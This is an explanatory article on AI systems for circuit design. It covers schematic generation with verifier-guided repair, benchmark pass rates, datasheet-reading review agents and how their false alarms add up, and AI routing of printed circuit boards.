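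As with ACE's component models, somebody has to check this data. In an audit of 482 pins, about 7 percent of the roles the language model assigned were wrong, as were 12 percent of the rules. Automatic checks and human corrections reduced these figures to about 1 and 2 percent. An open model called Gemma-4-31B passed 81.3 percent of the researchers' own tasks with the knowledge graph and 26.8 percent without it.

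The model writes its circuit in SKiDL, and the checker, which the researchers call a verifier, examines it in five layers. The most serious faults come first:

| Layer | What it checks | Starting score |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical basics | Supply and ground are separate, and power reaches every chip | 0.30 |
| Power circuits | Isolated sections stay apart, and power switches have the parts they need | 0.40 |
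| Pin roles | Pins on the same connection have compatible roles | 0.50 |
| Supporting circuits | Each type of chip has its usual capacitors and resistors | 0.60 |
| Structure | Known building blocks, such as a step-down converter, have the right shape | 0.70 |
| No faults | | 1.00 |

The first layer with a fault determines the starting score. The circuit then gets part of the way to the next layer's score, depending on how few errors it has:

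score = starting score + (next score − starting score) × (1 − errors ÷ maximum errors)

In one example, the model swapped the two outputs of a chip that drives power switches. That is one error in the pin-role layer, where the maximum is 50 errors, so the circuit scored 0.50 + 0.10 × (1 − 1/50) = 0.598. In another, a regulator's enable pin had no power. That is one error in the first layer, where the maximum is 10, so the circuit scored 0.30 + 0.10 × (1 − 1/10) = 0.39.

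The checker also identifies the wrong pin for the model, which matters more than the score. When the researchers gave Gemma only "pass" or "fail", its pass rate fell from 81.3 to 57.7 percent, and from 47.1 to 11.8 percent on hard tasks.

### Deciding which attempt to repair

PCBSchemaGen allows a first draft and up to three repairs, and a repair can start from an earlier version instead of the latest one. A circuit with a high score may be close to passing, or it may have a flaw that no small change can fix, in which case an earlier version would be a better place to start.

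Statisticians call this a **bandit problem**, after a gambler who must choose which slot machine to play while still learning how much each one pays. PCBSchemaGen estimates how well repairs to each version will score, with a range of uncertainty. It draws a random number from each range and repairs the version with the highest draw.

Suppose the first draft scores 0.39 and the repaired version scores 0.598. PCBSchemaGen gives the repaired version a starting estimate of (1 + 5 × 0.598) ÷ 7 = 0.57. The first draft's estimate started at 0.42 and rises to 0.44 because the repair went well. The ranges around the two estimates overlap, so PCBSchemaGen would work on the repaired version about 70 percent of the time and otherwise return to the first draft.

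This is clever, but most of the gain comes from having a repair loop at all. Zou and colleagues compared several ways to spend four calls to Gemma:

| Method | All tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate drafts, no repairs | 60.5% | 6.7% |
| Always repair the most promising version | 78.4% | 45.1% |
| Use the bandit method | 81.3% | 47.1% |

The best models did even better on the researchers' own 62 tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 94.0 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.3 percent, and on the hard tasks they passed about 85 and 84 percent. The researchers then stopped changing the system and tested it on 165 new tasks from public schematics, which used 439 different chips. GPT-5.4's score fell to 79.3 percent, which is the better guide to how the system would handle a new customer's design.

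A pass here means the checker found no faults, and the same checker had guided the repairs. An experienced board designer tested the checker by judging 300 circuits without seeing its results. Of the 150 circuits the checker had passed, the designer rejected ten, or 6.7 percent. Zou and colleagues suggest subtracting this from the pass rates, which would lower GPT-5.4's to 87.3 percent on the first set of tasks and 72.6 percent on the second. The checker doesn't test for heat or interference, or simulate how the circuit behaves.

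The researchers also built one of the designs, a 5,000-watt converter from mains to direct current for a battery storage system. PCBSchemaGen produced the schematic, an engineer spent about two hours on the layout, and a factory made the four-layer board. Zou and colleagues report that it powered up on the first attempt and met its specification. This is stronger evidence than passing the checker, but one board can't show how often the method succeeds. The project's July 2026 poster by Zou, Han and colleagues, also titled *PCBSchemaGen*, reports a lower overall pass rate of 77.5 percent because the tests used a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a slightly different set of tasks.

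Simulation can be part of the repair loop too, at least for power converters. Su, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Real Schematics*, described such a system in October. It calculates component values with standard formulas instead of leaving the arithmetic to a language model. For a simple step-down converter, the formula for the inductor is:

inductance = output voltage × (input voltage − output voltage) ÷ (ripple current × switching frequency × input voltage)

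A converter from 36 to 12 volts that switches 500,000 times a second, with a ripple current of 0.6 amps, needs an inductor of about 27 microhenries. The system then selects real parts and simulates the circuit. If the voltage or current would be too high for a part, the system looks for one with a higher rating, and if the output voltage is wrong, it recalculates the values. In a comparison by Su and colleagues, all of the full system's circuits passed simulation, compared with none from a language model alone, but the system handles only five types of converter. Many microcontrollers and digital sensors have no suitable simulation model, so pcbGPT relies on an AI reviewer.

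### Why the best score on HWE-Bench was 8 percent

*HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, March 2026) reported much worse results. It tested six models on 300 real board designs collected from public websites, along with 2,914 datasheets. Each model divided the device into modules, assigned components, wired each module and then joined the modules together. Software checked the connections against rules for that design and ran a circuit simulation. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got only 8.15 percent of the designs entirely right, and GPT-5.2 came second with 6.58 percent.

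Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5.16 percent on HWE-Bench and 94.3 percent on the PCBSchemaGen tests. Because both used the same model, most of that gap must come from the tests themselves rather than the age of the models, although the pcbGPT results show that newer models do help.

| | pcbGPT | PCBSchemaGen | HWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20, written for the test | 62 written for the test, 165 from public designs | 300 from public designs |
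| Help for the model | Part search, datasheet summaries, checks and repairs | Knowledge graph, checker and up to three repairs | Structured datasheets and four fixed stages |
| What counts as a pass | Exact match with a reference | No faults found by the checker | Rule checks, simulation and a fully working system |
| Best pass rate | 90% (published June 2026) | 94.3% and 79.3% (April 2026) | 8.15% (March 2026) |

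HWE-Bench has larger circuits than pcbGPT's test. Eleven of the 20 pcbGPT tasks have 50 pins or fewer, compared with 18 of the 300 in HWE-Bench. On the four pcbGPT tasks with more than 100 pins, GPT-5.1 did not match the reference in any of its 20 runs, even with the tools and repairs. GPT-5.3-Codex matched it in 13 of 20.

Repairs explain another part of the gap. Qiu and colleagues don't describe returning the check results to the model for another attempt. In the PCBSchemaGen tests, Gemma scored seven times as high on hard tasks with repairs as with the same number of separate drafts.

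The definition of a pass probably matters just as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 77.73 percent of the rule checks and 67.92 percent of the simulation tests. If these figures were shares of whole designs, at least 45.65 percent of the designs (77.73 + 67.92 − 100) would have passed both. The figures therefore seem to count individual checks, and a design must pass all of its checks to be right. If a design had ten independent checks and a 77.73 percent chance of passing each, it would have about an 8 percent chance of passing them all.

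The low score may also be partly unfair. Qiu and colleagues admit that a circuit can have many valid designs and that no single set of rules covers them all, so some working circuits may have failed the rule checks. They also write that most models did better in simulation than on the rule checks, but in their tables all six did worse.

There seem to be no published HWE-Bench scores for newer models, or for any model with a repair loop. The 8.15 percent result therefore shows how older models did on whole boards with little help, but doesn't establish the limit of the method.

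### When five attempts are better than one

GPT-5.3-Codex's pass@5 of 1.00 seems to imply that anyone could get a working circuit by running pcbGPT five times. Its pass@1 on hard tasks was 0.72. If each attempt independently had a 72 percent chance of success, all five would fail only about 0.2 percent of the time (0.28⁵).

However, 0.72 is an average over five very different tasks. The model succeeded in all five attempts on both the audio recorder and the long-range radio sensor. It succeeded four times out of five on the motion logger, three times on the vehicle tracker and only once on a sensor for CAN, the network used in cars. If these success rates are the true chances, five new attempts at the CAN sensor would all fail 33 percent of the time. Averaged over the five tasks, the chance that all five attempts fail is about 7 percent, about 40 times the first estimate.

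The other models show the same effect in their actual results. The middle column gives the pass@5 that each model would have if every attempt had the same independent chance of success:

| Model, hard tasks | Pass@1 | Pass@5 if independent | Pass@5 measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

GPT-5.1 got the audio recorder right in three of its five runs and solved none of the other four tasks. Five tasks are too few for precise figures, but there are good reasons to expect repeated attempts at the same task to fail together. All the attempts start from the same request, so the model may fill a gap in it with the same wrong assumption each time. The model also has the same weaknesses in every attempt. pcbGPT can also save a datasheet summary and reuse it, in which case one mistake in the summary would affect every later attempt.

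Even when one of the five circuits works, the user has to find it. King and colleagues had a reference design for every task, but a customer with a new product has none. Choosing one of the five at random brings the chance of success back to 72 percent. A checker improves the odds, but how much depends on the difficulty of the task. Suppose a user generates circuits until one passes a checker that accepts every working circuit but also misses some faulty ones. The chance that the accepted circuit works is then:

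| Chance that one attempt works | No checker | Checker misses half of the faulty circuits | Checker misses a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 72% | 84% | 93% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 56% |

On a task as hard as the CAN sensor, then, even the better checker would leave the user with a faulty circuit almost half the time, because most of the circuits it checks are faulty and it fails to catch some of them.

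Comparing the attempts can help an engineer find mistakes. If four circuits have pull-up resistors and the fifth doesn't, the engineer knows where to look. But all five may share the same mistake, so the engineer still needs to check the datasheet.

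## Checking a schematic against the datasheets

A schematic can contain the same mistakes whether an engineer, ACE or a language model drew it, so someone has to compare it with the datasheets before the company orders boards. ECAD tools have long included an electrical rules check (ERC), but it doesn't use datasheets. AVE is one of several new products that use AI agents to read datasheets.

### What an electrical rules check misses

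An ERC mainly compares pin types. In KiCad, for example, every pin on a component's symbol has a label such as input, output, power input or passive. The tool looks up each pair of labels on a connection in a table of permitted combinations. Two outputs on the same connection are an error, because one might pull the wire high while the other pulls it low. The ERC also reports unconnected pins and power inputs with no power source. Electronic Specifier points out, citing KiCad's documentation, that a clean result can't guarantee that the design will work.

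Resistor pins are passive, and passive pins may connect to almost anything. An electrical rules check (ERC) therefore accepts a resistor of any value nearly anywhere on a schematic.

On a voltage regulator, the value can decide whether the board works. Many regulators let the engineer set the output voltage with two resistors. R1 runs from the output to the chip's feedback pin, and R2 runs from the feedback pin to ground, so the feedback pin receives a fixed fraction of the output, R2 ÷ (R1 + R2). The chip adjusts its output until the voltage on that pin equals a reference voltage inside the chip. This gives:

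output = reference × (1 + R1 ÷ R2)

Suppose the reference is 0.8 volts, R1 is 31.6 kilohms and R2 is 10 kilohms. The output is 0.8 × (1 + 31.6 ÷ 10) = 3.33 volts, which suits chips that need 3.3 volts. If the engineer swaps the two resistor values, the output is 0.8 × (1 + 10 ÷ 31.6) = 1.05 volts, and those chips will probably never start. The ERC passes both versions because the same pins are connected in the same way. On a board that needs 1.05 volts, the opposite swap would deliver 3.33 volts and might destroy the chip.

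The resistors can also become wrong when the regulator is replaced. Ratner and Dumont's *Bringing AI into hardware design reviews* describes a company that has to replace a discontinued part in a hurry and picks a substitute with a different reference voltage. If the new regulator had the same pins but a reference of 0.6 volts, the old resistors would set the output to 2.50 volts.

An ERC also relies on the symbol being right. If a chip's symbol has two pins swapped, every schematic that uses it will have the fault and still pass. Even with a correct symbol, the check can confirm only that a microcontroller's reset pin is connected to something, not that it is connected to the reset circuit in the datasheet. The reset-pin example comes from *DRCY* (Dumont, Herbert and colleagues, 2026).

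Simulation would catch the swapped resistors, but an engineer first has to find or build a model of each chip and specify the inputs. A reviewer can instead find the reference voltage in the datasheet, work out which resistor is R1, calculate the output voltage, and compare it with the voltage the engineer wanted. The connection's name, such as "3V3", may be the only record of that intended voltage. If the name is "SENSOR_SUPPLY", the reviewer has to look up what voltage the sensor needs.

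### What Circuit Mind has published about AVE

AVE stands for Agentic Verification Engine. A group of AI agents compares the schematic with the datasheets and the customer's own design rules, according to Dina. The agents then review their findings and drop the unfounded ones before the engineer sees the list. AVE works inside the customer's existing design software.

The company rules could be as valuable as the datasheets. For example, a manufacturer might require every capacitor to be rated for at least twice its operating voltage, because capacitors with less margin have failed in its products before. The capacitor's datasheet would give the rating but not this rule.

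Circuit Mind does not appear to have published error rates for AVE. A buyer therefore can't tell what share of real faults it finds, how many false alarms it raises, or how often the self-review discards a correct finding. The company also hasn't said which language models AVE uses, how many times they check each circuit, or how long a check takes.

Customers who also use ACE should ask whether AVE reads each datasheet afresh or relies on ACE's component models, mistakes included.

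### How DRCY reviews a schematic

DRCY does a similar job, and its design is public. Its maker, AllSpice, runs a platform where hardware teams store and review their designs. When an engineer submits a design, the platform converts the ECAD files into structured text that lists the components, pins and connections. DRCY then checks the schematic page by page.

First, an agent sorts the components on a page into groups that work together, such as a regulator with its feedback resistors and capacitors. Reviewing the whole page at once could exceed the amount of text a model can accept, and would spread its attention too thinly.

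The choice of groups can affect what DRCY finds, because each reviewing agent receives the schematic but only the datasheet information for the parts in its own group. If the greenhouse sensor's microcontroller and temperature sensor were in separate groups, an agent checking one might not have the voltage limits of the other.

Next, DRCY looks for the datasheets. According to AllSpice's *Using AI in schematic design reviews*, it first checks the team's uploads, then links in the schematic, then the company's parts library, and finally manufacturers and the distributor DigiKey. One agent uses the table of contents or page thumbnails to select the pages on pins, electrical limits and recommended circuits. Another turns these into a short extract.

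A third agent scores the extract out of 10, using these weights:

| What the extract should cover | Weight |
|---|---|
| Functions of the pins | 40% |
| Features of the component | 25% |
| Advice on using the component | 20% |
| Typical circuits | 15% |

If the score is too low and DRCY has another source for the datasheet, it tries again, up to five attempts in all, and keeps the best extract. It stores that extract for seven days so later reviews can reuse it.

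An extract that was perfect except for the typical circuits would score 8.5. That could well be above the customer's threshold, although for some sensors the pull-up resistors appear in the drawing of a typical circuit. The score also seems to measure coverage more than accuracy. An extract that covered everything but gave a reference voltage of 0.6 volts instead of 0.8 could still get a high score.

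By default, DRCY uses a weaker language model to read the datasheets and a stronger one to review the circuit. Dumont and colleagues justify this by describing extraction as the more mechanical task. This split also keeps costs down, since datasheets are long, but it limits the stronger model's accuracy to that of the weaker model's extract.

Several copies of the reviewing agent now check each group separately. Each copy gets the same schematic, datasheet extracts and checklist, and gives a verdict on every pin. Their verdicts may differ because a language model can respond differently to the same request.

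A consensus agent combines the reviewers' findings. If several reviewers reported the same fault, it keeps the finding and gives it higher confidence. If only one did, it checks the finding against the schematic and the extracts before including it. It also re-examines cases where reviewers contradict each other.

The last agent groups findings that have the same cause. If an engineer swaps two wires between a microcontroller and a connector, four pins are wrong, but the engineer needs only one comment. DRCY posts that comment on the schematic with its reasoning, a table of the affected pins and a link to the datasheet.

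DRCY checks a typical 10-page schematic, with 50 to 100 different components, in less than 20 minutes. For a revised design, it can limit its check to the pages that changed. The team can also set a time limit, after which DRCY posts comments on the pages it has finished. An engineer who sees no comments on a page should make sure that DRCY checked it.

Dumont and colleagues report no accuracy figures. Their paper accompanied a conference demonstration in which they planned to show DRCY reviewing a board with deliberate errors. The demonstration can show how the tool works, but reviewing one board chosen by the seller doesn't measure how often the tool is right.

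### What companies report from use

AllSpice has published several examples of faults that DRCY found in customers' designs and in demonstrations. In one design, a regulator labelled 1.8 volts had feedback resistors that would have produced a different voltage, and DRCY suggested a standard resistor value to correct it. In another, someone had swapped the data-in and data-out pins of a microcontroller's programming connection. Dumont's *Under the hood* describes a third design, which had 310 nanofarads of capacitance where page 3 of the datasheet called for 10 microfarads, about 32 times as much.

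An ERC could have passed all three. The examples show that DRCY can find faults that depend on a datasheet, but AllSpice chose them and hasn't said how many other findings were wrong or how many faults DRCY missed. The company acknowledges that both happen. Dumont writes that "Some findings will be wrong, more so on an unfinished design", presumably because an unfinished schematic has many pins that the engineer hasn't connected yet.

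A public challenge was a slightly better test. The driver-assistance company comma.ai designed a small board for testing cables, put bugs into its schematic, layout and firmware (the software that runs on the board), and offered a prize for finding them. The board design company Diode ran its own AI reviewer on the files. According to Ur Rehman, who heads an engineering team at Diode, the reviewer found 22 bugs and the company won the $1,000 prize.

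That is a good result, and this time the seller hadn't chosen the bugs. The detection rate is still unknown, because comma.ai's description, *harness_tester_challenge*, mentions only "a handful" of serious bugs in each of the three parts. The false-alarm rate is also unclear. A picture of the reviewer's report lists 24 bugs rather than 22, and Ur Rehman doesn't explain the difference. The two extra findings could be duplicates, false alarms or real faults that comma.ai hadn't planted. The 22 also include layout and firmware bugs, so they are weak evidence of how well the reviewer checks schematics alone.

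### Measured error rates for narrower checkers

The best published figures come from a tool that looks for only one kind of fault. Servers contain small management controllers that monitor the hardware's health, and engineers must check that each warning signal on a board can reach one. Tracing the signals on a complex board by hand can take several weeks. Jaradat, Ghali and colleagues automated the task in *An LLM-Orchestrated Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Verifying Diagnostic Signal Reachability in Electronic Systems* (2026). They tested their method on 421 signals from five production boards. Experts had already established the correct answer for each signal.

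The NetFlow-DSR system divides the work between a language model and ordinary software. The language model identifies the controllers and works out what each device does. The software then traces the connections through the netlist, treating a signal as the same one even if its name changes after it passes through a resistor. It does not trace through supply and ground connections, because almost every part on the board shares them and tracing through them would make every signal appear to reach every controller.

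The software reports a signal as monitored only if it can show a complete path to a controller. In the test, every signal it reported as monitored was monitored, so it missed no real gaps. Its F1 score, which combines this 100 percent precision with recall (the share of monitored signals it recognised), was 0.944. Recall was therefore 0.944 ÷ (2 − 0.944), or about 89 percent, and the software raised false alarms on the other 11 percent of monitored signals.

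Jaradat and colleagues accepted those false alarms on purpose, because a false alarm only takes up some of an engineer's time, whereas a missed gap could end up in every server built to that design. They also repeated part of the test with three language models. The system missed no gaps with any of them, but the number of false alarms depended on how accurate the model was about the devices. AVE and DRCY look for many kinds of fault for which no such proof exists, so they may do worse.

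DEVICES, a system from the University of Michigan, comes closer to a general datasheet check. It works before anyone has drawn a schematic, using the datasheets and a plain description of which parts will connect. *LLM-Driven, Datasheet-Aware Automated Hardware Compatibility Verification...* (Qiao and Dick, 2026) reports that DEVICES judged compatibility correctly 97.5 percent of the time on seven designs with 34 datasheets.

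Accuracy can mislead when faults are rare. If a board has 2,000 connections and four faults, a tool that approves every connection is 99.8 percent accurate but finds none of the faults. Anyone comparing checkers needs to know both how many faults each one finds and how many false alarms it raises.

Qiao and Dick also tried giving GPT-5.4 the complete datasheets. Five of them came to about 223,000 tokens. The model left out several properties needed for the check, even when they supplied the criteria, and it left out more as they added datasheets. DEVICES instead stores the properties in a database and retrieves only those relevant to a particular connection. The language model then writes a short program to compare the numbers instead of doing the arithmetic itself. The system can't yet handle switching regulators, because their datasheets give the efficiency as graphs.

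PCBSchemaGen, a system that generates circuits, includes a checker whose verdicts agreed closely with an expert's in a blind review of more than 500 samples (Peng, 2026). The agreement score was 0.913, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But the checker judges circuits that a language model has built from parts already in its database, which is easier than judging whatever a customer's engineers might draw.

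### How false alarms add up

In a hypothetical example, a board has 2,000 connections, four of which are wrong. A checker finds three of the errors and wrongly flags 1 percent of the correct connections. One percent of 1,996 is about 20, so the engineer receives about 23 findings, of which only three are real.

Suppose the checker then reviews its own findings, as AVE does, and removes 80 percent of the false alarms. About four false alarms remain, so the engineer gets about seven findings, three of which are real.

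The same review might also remove a real finding. The engineer would then have a list of six, shorter than before, and two of the four errors would go unreported:

| | Real errors reported | False alarms | Real errors missed | Share of findings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-review | 3 | 20 | 1 | 13% |
| Self-review removes 80% of false alarms | 3 | 4 | 1 | 43% |
| Self-review also removes a real finding | 2 | 4 | 2 | 33% |

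If each finding takes 15 minutes to check, removing 16 false alarms saves four hours. That time costs about $250 for an engineer who costs $10,000 a month and works 160 hours. A month's delay for two such engineers costs $20,000, or 80 times as much. On these figures, the self-review would save money only if it caused such a delay on fewer than one board in 80.

That comparison is a bit harsh on self-review. A colleague might still find the discarded error, and some errors don't require a respin. Engineers also get tired of false alarms, and someone who has dismissed the first dozen findings may dismiss a real one too quickly. Ur Rehman even says that a bad AI reviewer is worse than none, because an engineer then has to review the review.

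A sensible compromise would be to keep the discarded findings in a second list, with the reason each was discarded. The engineer could look through the ones about supply voltages and ignore the rest. Buyers should ask whether AVE keeps such a list.

The number of false alarms depends heavily on the assumed rate of 1 percent. At the 11 percent that Jaradat and colleagues accepted for their narrower task, the same board would produce more than 200. The number also hardly changes as the design improves. After the engineer has corrected three of the four errors, the next review would again produce about 20 false alarms, along with at most one real error.

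A team can measure these rates by running the checker on the faulty version of an old board whose mistakes it already knows. It would need quite a few known mistakes for a useful estimate. If the checker finds three out of four, its true detection rate could be from about 19 to 99 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). Finding 30 out of 40 would narrow the range to roughly 59 to 87 percent.

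### When every reviewer makes the same mistake

Repeating the review looks like a good way to reduce both kinds of error. Suppose three reviewers check the same board with the same rates as before, and their mistakes are independent. The results depend on how many of them have to agree:

| Keep a finding if reported by | Real errors found, out of 4 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer, working alone | 3.0 | 20 |
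| Any of the three | 3.9 | 59 |
| At least two of the three | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| All three | 1.7 | almost none |

A two-out-of-three vote finds more errors than a single review and removes nearly all the false alarms. DRCY relies on the same idea, but its consensus agent can also keep a finding from only one reviewer.

But the reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because DRCY's reviewers all work from the same datasheet extracts. Suppose mistakes in the extracts caused half of the 20 false alarms. All three reviewers would then raise the same ten, and the vote would leave about ten false alarms instead of 0.6. If an extract omits the fact that would reveal an error, reviewers are also unlikely to find the error, however many there are.

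The extract for the regulator with the 0.8-volt reference might wrongly give 0.6 volts, for example if the datasheet covers two versions of the chip. Every reviewer would then calculate an output of 2.50 volts instead of 3.33 and report a fault, even though the resistors are correct. The consensus agent would keep these matching findings with higher confidence.

The opposite error, approving a faulty circuit, is more dangerous. If R1 were 45.3 kilohms and R2 were 10 kilohms, the reviewers would calculate 0.6 × 5.53 = 3.32 volts and approve the circuit. The real output would be 4.42 volts, enough to damage many 3.3-volt chips. An AI agent that designed the circuit from the same extract might well choose those resistors, and the reviewers would miss its mistake because they had made the same one.

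Mistakes in extracts are hard to eliminate. In PCBSchemaGen, the language model got some pin roles wrong even though it could choose only from a fixed list. Zou and colleagues report that the errors involved pins with an ambiguous purpose, chips whose pins can have different uses in small packages, and manufacturers' unusual names. A second reading by the same model would probably get many of the same pins wrong.

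DRCY's consensus agent can use a different language model from the reviewers. This could help if the reviewers reasoned badly, but the consensus agent receives the same extracts, so it could rely on the same errors in them. A better safeguard would be to have a second model read the original datasheet pages for the most important values, without seeing the first extract. This would cost more, and both models can still misread the same confusing table.

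DRCY also cites the datasheet page behind each finding. An engineer who opens the page will see the 0.8-volt reference and can dismiss the false alarm in a minute. But when DRCY misses an error, the engineer has no finding to look up. Engineers should therefore still check by hand the few values that could destroy a board. A board with five adjustable supply voltages needs only five of these checks.

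### What the engineer still has to decide

Many findings are differences from the datasheet that may or may not be faults. BV Circuits, a startup with a similar checker, points out that experienced engineers sometimes depart from the manufacturer's recommended circuit on purpose. With the missing capacitance, for example, an engineer might know that a plug-in module supplies the rest. The engineer also has to choose the fix. If a regulator's voltage is wrong, the fix might be a new resistor or a different regulator that the company already has in stock.

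Other decisions depend on facts that neither the schematic nor the datasheets contain. Ur Rehman gives the examples of an enable pin that the engineer plans to control later and a connector that has to match a particular cable. For the audio recorder, someone has to decide whether 70 minutes of storage is enough. A checker can flag such questions, but it can't answer them unless the team has written the answers down.

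The team should also decide which checks need AI. AllSpice recommends fixed rules for checks that must give the same result every time, such as whether a manufacturer is about to discontinue a part. The capacitor check could also use a fixed rule once the parts list includes voltage ratings. That would leave the AI agents to interpret the datasheets, and would remove a source of false alarms.

DRCY doesn't review layouts, and engineers make every sign-off decision, according to Dumont. To make those decisions, they need to see how the tool reached its findings. Electronic Design's *Can AI Really Review a Schematic?* (2026) argues that AI becomes an engineering tool only when every conclusion can be traced to the schematic and the bill of materials.

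An engineer can mark one of DRCY's findings as wrong and give a one-line reason, which DRCY takes into account in later reviews. This should reduce repeated false alarms from one revision to the next. But suppose an engineer dismisses a warning about missing pull-up resistors because the sensor module has its own. If a colleague later switches to a bare sensor chip, the warning will be correct, but the old correction might suppress it. The reason should therefore name the exact module, and someone should review the corrections whenever the parts change.

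## Getting from a schematic to a working board

Once engineers have approved the schematic, they still need a layout and a working prototype. Circuit Mind told EEJournal in 2024 that it didn't help with layout. That still seems to be true, since ACE and AVE, the two products Dina described in October 2026, both stop at the schematic. For now, a customer who buys both still needs a layout tool and somebody to use it. The new money is meant to cover further stages, which could include layout, simulation or testing, but the company doesn't appear to have named them.

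### From symbols to copper

The engineer first gives every symbol on the schematic a footprint, or pattern of copper pads. Manufacturers often sell the same chip in several packages, and the pin order can differ between them. On a three-pin regulator, pin 2 might be the output in one package and the input in another. If the symbol belongs to one package and the footprint to the other, the batteries will feed the regulator's output. The layout still matches the netlist, so an automatic comparison of the two won't detect the error.

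The engineer then places the parts and routes the tracks. Two tracks on the same layer can't cross, so one has to go around or pass through a **via**, a plated hole that leads to another layer of the board.

The same schematic can produce a board that overheats or one that doesn't, depending on how much copper surrounds its chips. A simple regulator that turns 5 volts into 3.3 volts and supplies half an amp gives off (5 − 3.3) × 0.5 = 0.85 watts of heat. Its temperature might rise by 50°C per watt with plenty of copper around it, and by 150°C per watt with very little. On a 40°C day, the chip would reach about 83°C on the first board and 168°C on the second, and many chips tolerate at most 125°C.

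Track length matters for fast signals, which travel roughly 15 centimetres per nanosecond. On a memory link that carries 3.2 billion bits a second on each wire, each bit lasts 0.31 nanoseconds. A track 10 millimetres longer than its neighbours delays its bits by 0.07 nanoseconds, about a fifth of a bit's duration. The greenhouse sensor's two-wire link is thousands of times slower, so its tracks don't need matching lengths. Layout also affects interference. Every current flows in a loop, and a larger loop radiates more, so engineers usually put an unbroken sheet of ground copper under fast signals to give the current a short return path.

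When the layout is finished, the ECAD tool runs a design rules check (DRC), an automatic test for physical faults such as missing connections and tracks that are too close together. The DRC compares the board with limits the engineer has entered. It doesn't normally calculate the regulator's temperature or the strength of the interference, so the engineer needs a separate simulation or a prototype to find them.

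### How well AI agents route boards

Routing suits AI agents in that software can check the result. *PCBWorld* (Song, Bae and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment that LG AI Research built around KiCad. An agent receives a board with its parts in place but no tracks. It selects a connection and a starting pad, then draws a track to another point or through a via. KiCad works out the exact path, pushing existing tracks aside or going around them. After every operation, the agent receives the new state of the board and the results of the design rule check (DRC).

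A board passes only if it has every connection and no violations. Among boards that pass, PCBWorld prefers the one with the lowest total of:

(length weight × total track length) + (via weight × number of vias)

Song and colleagues compared three kinds of routing method. Rule-based routers, such as the open-source Freerouting, follow search procedures that people wrote by hand. Reinforcement learning trained a small neural network by trial and error on 10,000 computer-generated boards, with the main version using a training method called PPO. The language models had no special training in routing and chose each operation after reading a text description of the board.

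After each operation, the neural network received a reward equal to the change in the board's rating. If the rating went from −20 to −14, then to −15 and finally to −4, the rewards would be +6, −1 and +11. They add up to the same 16 points as a single reward at the end, but they also show which operation made the board worse. The network trained this way passed 45 percent of the medium boards, compared with 38 percent for one rewarded only at the end.

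| Method | Generated boards (8–21 pads) | Small real boards (6–31 pads) | Medium real boards (31–100 pads) | Time per attempt, medium boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freerouting (rules) | 100% | 80% | **78%** | 10 seconds |
| KiCadRoutingTools (rules) | 100% | 74% | 20% | 3 seconds |
| OrthoRoute (rules) | 1% | 2% | 0% | 9 seconds |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 100% | **86%** | 45% | 11 seconds |
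| GPT-5.4 (language model) | 96% | 65% | 0% | 14 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-397B (language model) | 33% | 34% | 0% | 4 minutes |

Methods whose results vary from run to run had five attempts at each board, and the table counts only the best-rated one. That is a fair way to use a router, because a user can compare the five boards with the DRC without knowing the right answer, but there is no such test for choosing among five different schematics from a language model.

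PPO beat Freerouting on small boards but fell well behind on medium ones, which have up to five times as many pads as any board it had trained on. A variant that couldn't use KiCad's router to finish connections still passed 94 percent of the small boards, so the network wasn't simply relying on that router.

GPT-5.4 passed none of the ten medium boards and wasn't close, making only 62 percent of the connections. The sample was small because running the language models was expensive, and zero passes out of ten is compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 31 percent. Freerouting made nearly every connection but still failed about a fifth of the time, because a single violation or missing track is enough to fail a board.

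"Medium" is small by commercial standards. If the greenhouse sensor had a 48-pin microcontroller, a regulator and a temperature sensor with ten pins between them, and 17 two-pin parts, it would have 92 pads. Song and colleagues also collected 292 large boards, with 101 to 2,103 pads, but set them aside for future research, so their results can't show how any of these methods would handle a complex product.

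Feedback from KiCad made a big difference to GPT-5.4 on the small boards:

| How GPT-5.4 worked | Boards passed | Average violations |
|---|---|---|
| One operation at a time, with feedback | 65% | 1.3 |
| All operations planned in advance | 19% | 16.3 |
| Tracks written directly into the board file | 2% | 34.6 |

GPT-5.4 is now well behind the best models, and its zero on medium boards doesn't establish a limit for current ones. OpenAI has since presented GPT-6 Astra as able to turn a supplied schematic into a fully routed KiCad board. Commercial layout software has already produced working files for larger boards, with human help. Quilter's *Design Files* reports that engineers spent about 38.5 hours on a two-board computer, and includes both the software's raw layout and the version people cleaned up for the manufacturer.

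PCBWorld tests routing but not placement, which largely determines heat, interference and how hard the routing will be. *PCBRouteAgent*, a follow-up from November 2026, uses the same boards with the parts already in place. *PCB-Bench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does cover placement, but through questions about boards. It has about 3,700 text items annotated by experts, along with tasks that use images and real design files. A high score would show that a model understands layouts, but not that it can produce them.

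### What gets lost between tools

An AI agent can produce a board that looks right but doesn't behave as the design requires, according to *EDA Bench*, a set of 35 tasks in which agents rebuild open-source boards in KiCad. A common reason is that the layout tool wasn't given information the circuit's designer had.

The greenhouse sensor's netlist records that the antenna connects to the microcontroller's radio pin, but not that the antenna needs a strip of board free of copper or that it should be well away from the steel-cased batteries. Someone with only the netlist might put the antenna beside the battery holder because there is space. All the connections would be correct, and the board would pass the DRC unless somebody had marked the area as off limits.

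Metal that close can detune an antenna and absorb or block part of its signal. If the sensor lost nine-tenths of its radio power, its range in open air would fall to about a third (1 ÷ √10), for example from 100 metres to 32.

Other knowledge can disappear in the same way:

| What the designer knows | What the netlist records | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| A capacitor must sit right beside the microcontroller's supply pin | The capacitor connects the supply to ground | The supply voltage dips when the radio switches on |
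| The temperature sensor must be away from warm parts | The sensor's supply, data and clock connections | The readings are too high |
| Two connections carry dangerous voltages | The names of the connections | The tracks are too close together |

An ECAD project can hold much of this information if someone enters it. A footprint can include a forbidden area around an antenna, and the engineer can group connections into classes, each with its own track width and spacing. ACE exports footprints only "sometimes", so a team that draws the missing ones also has to add these areas.

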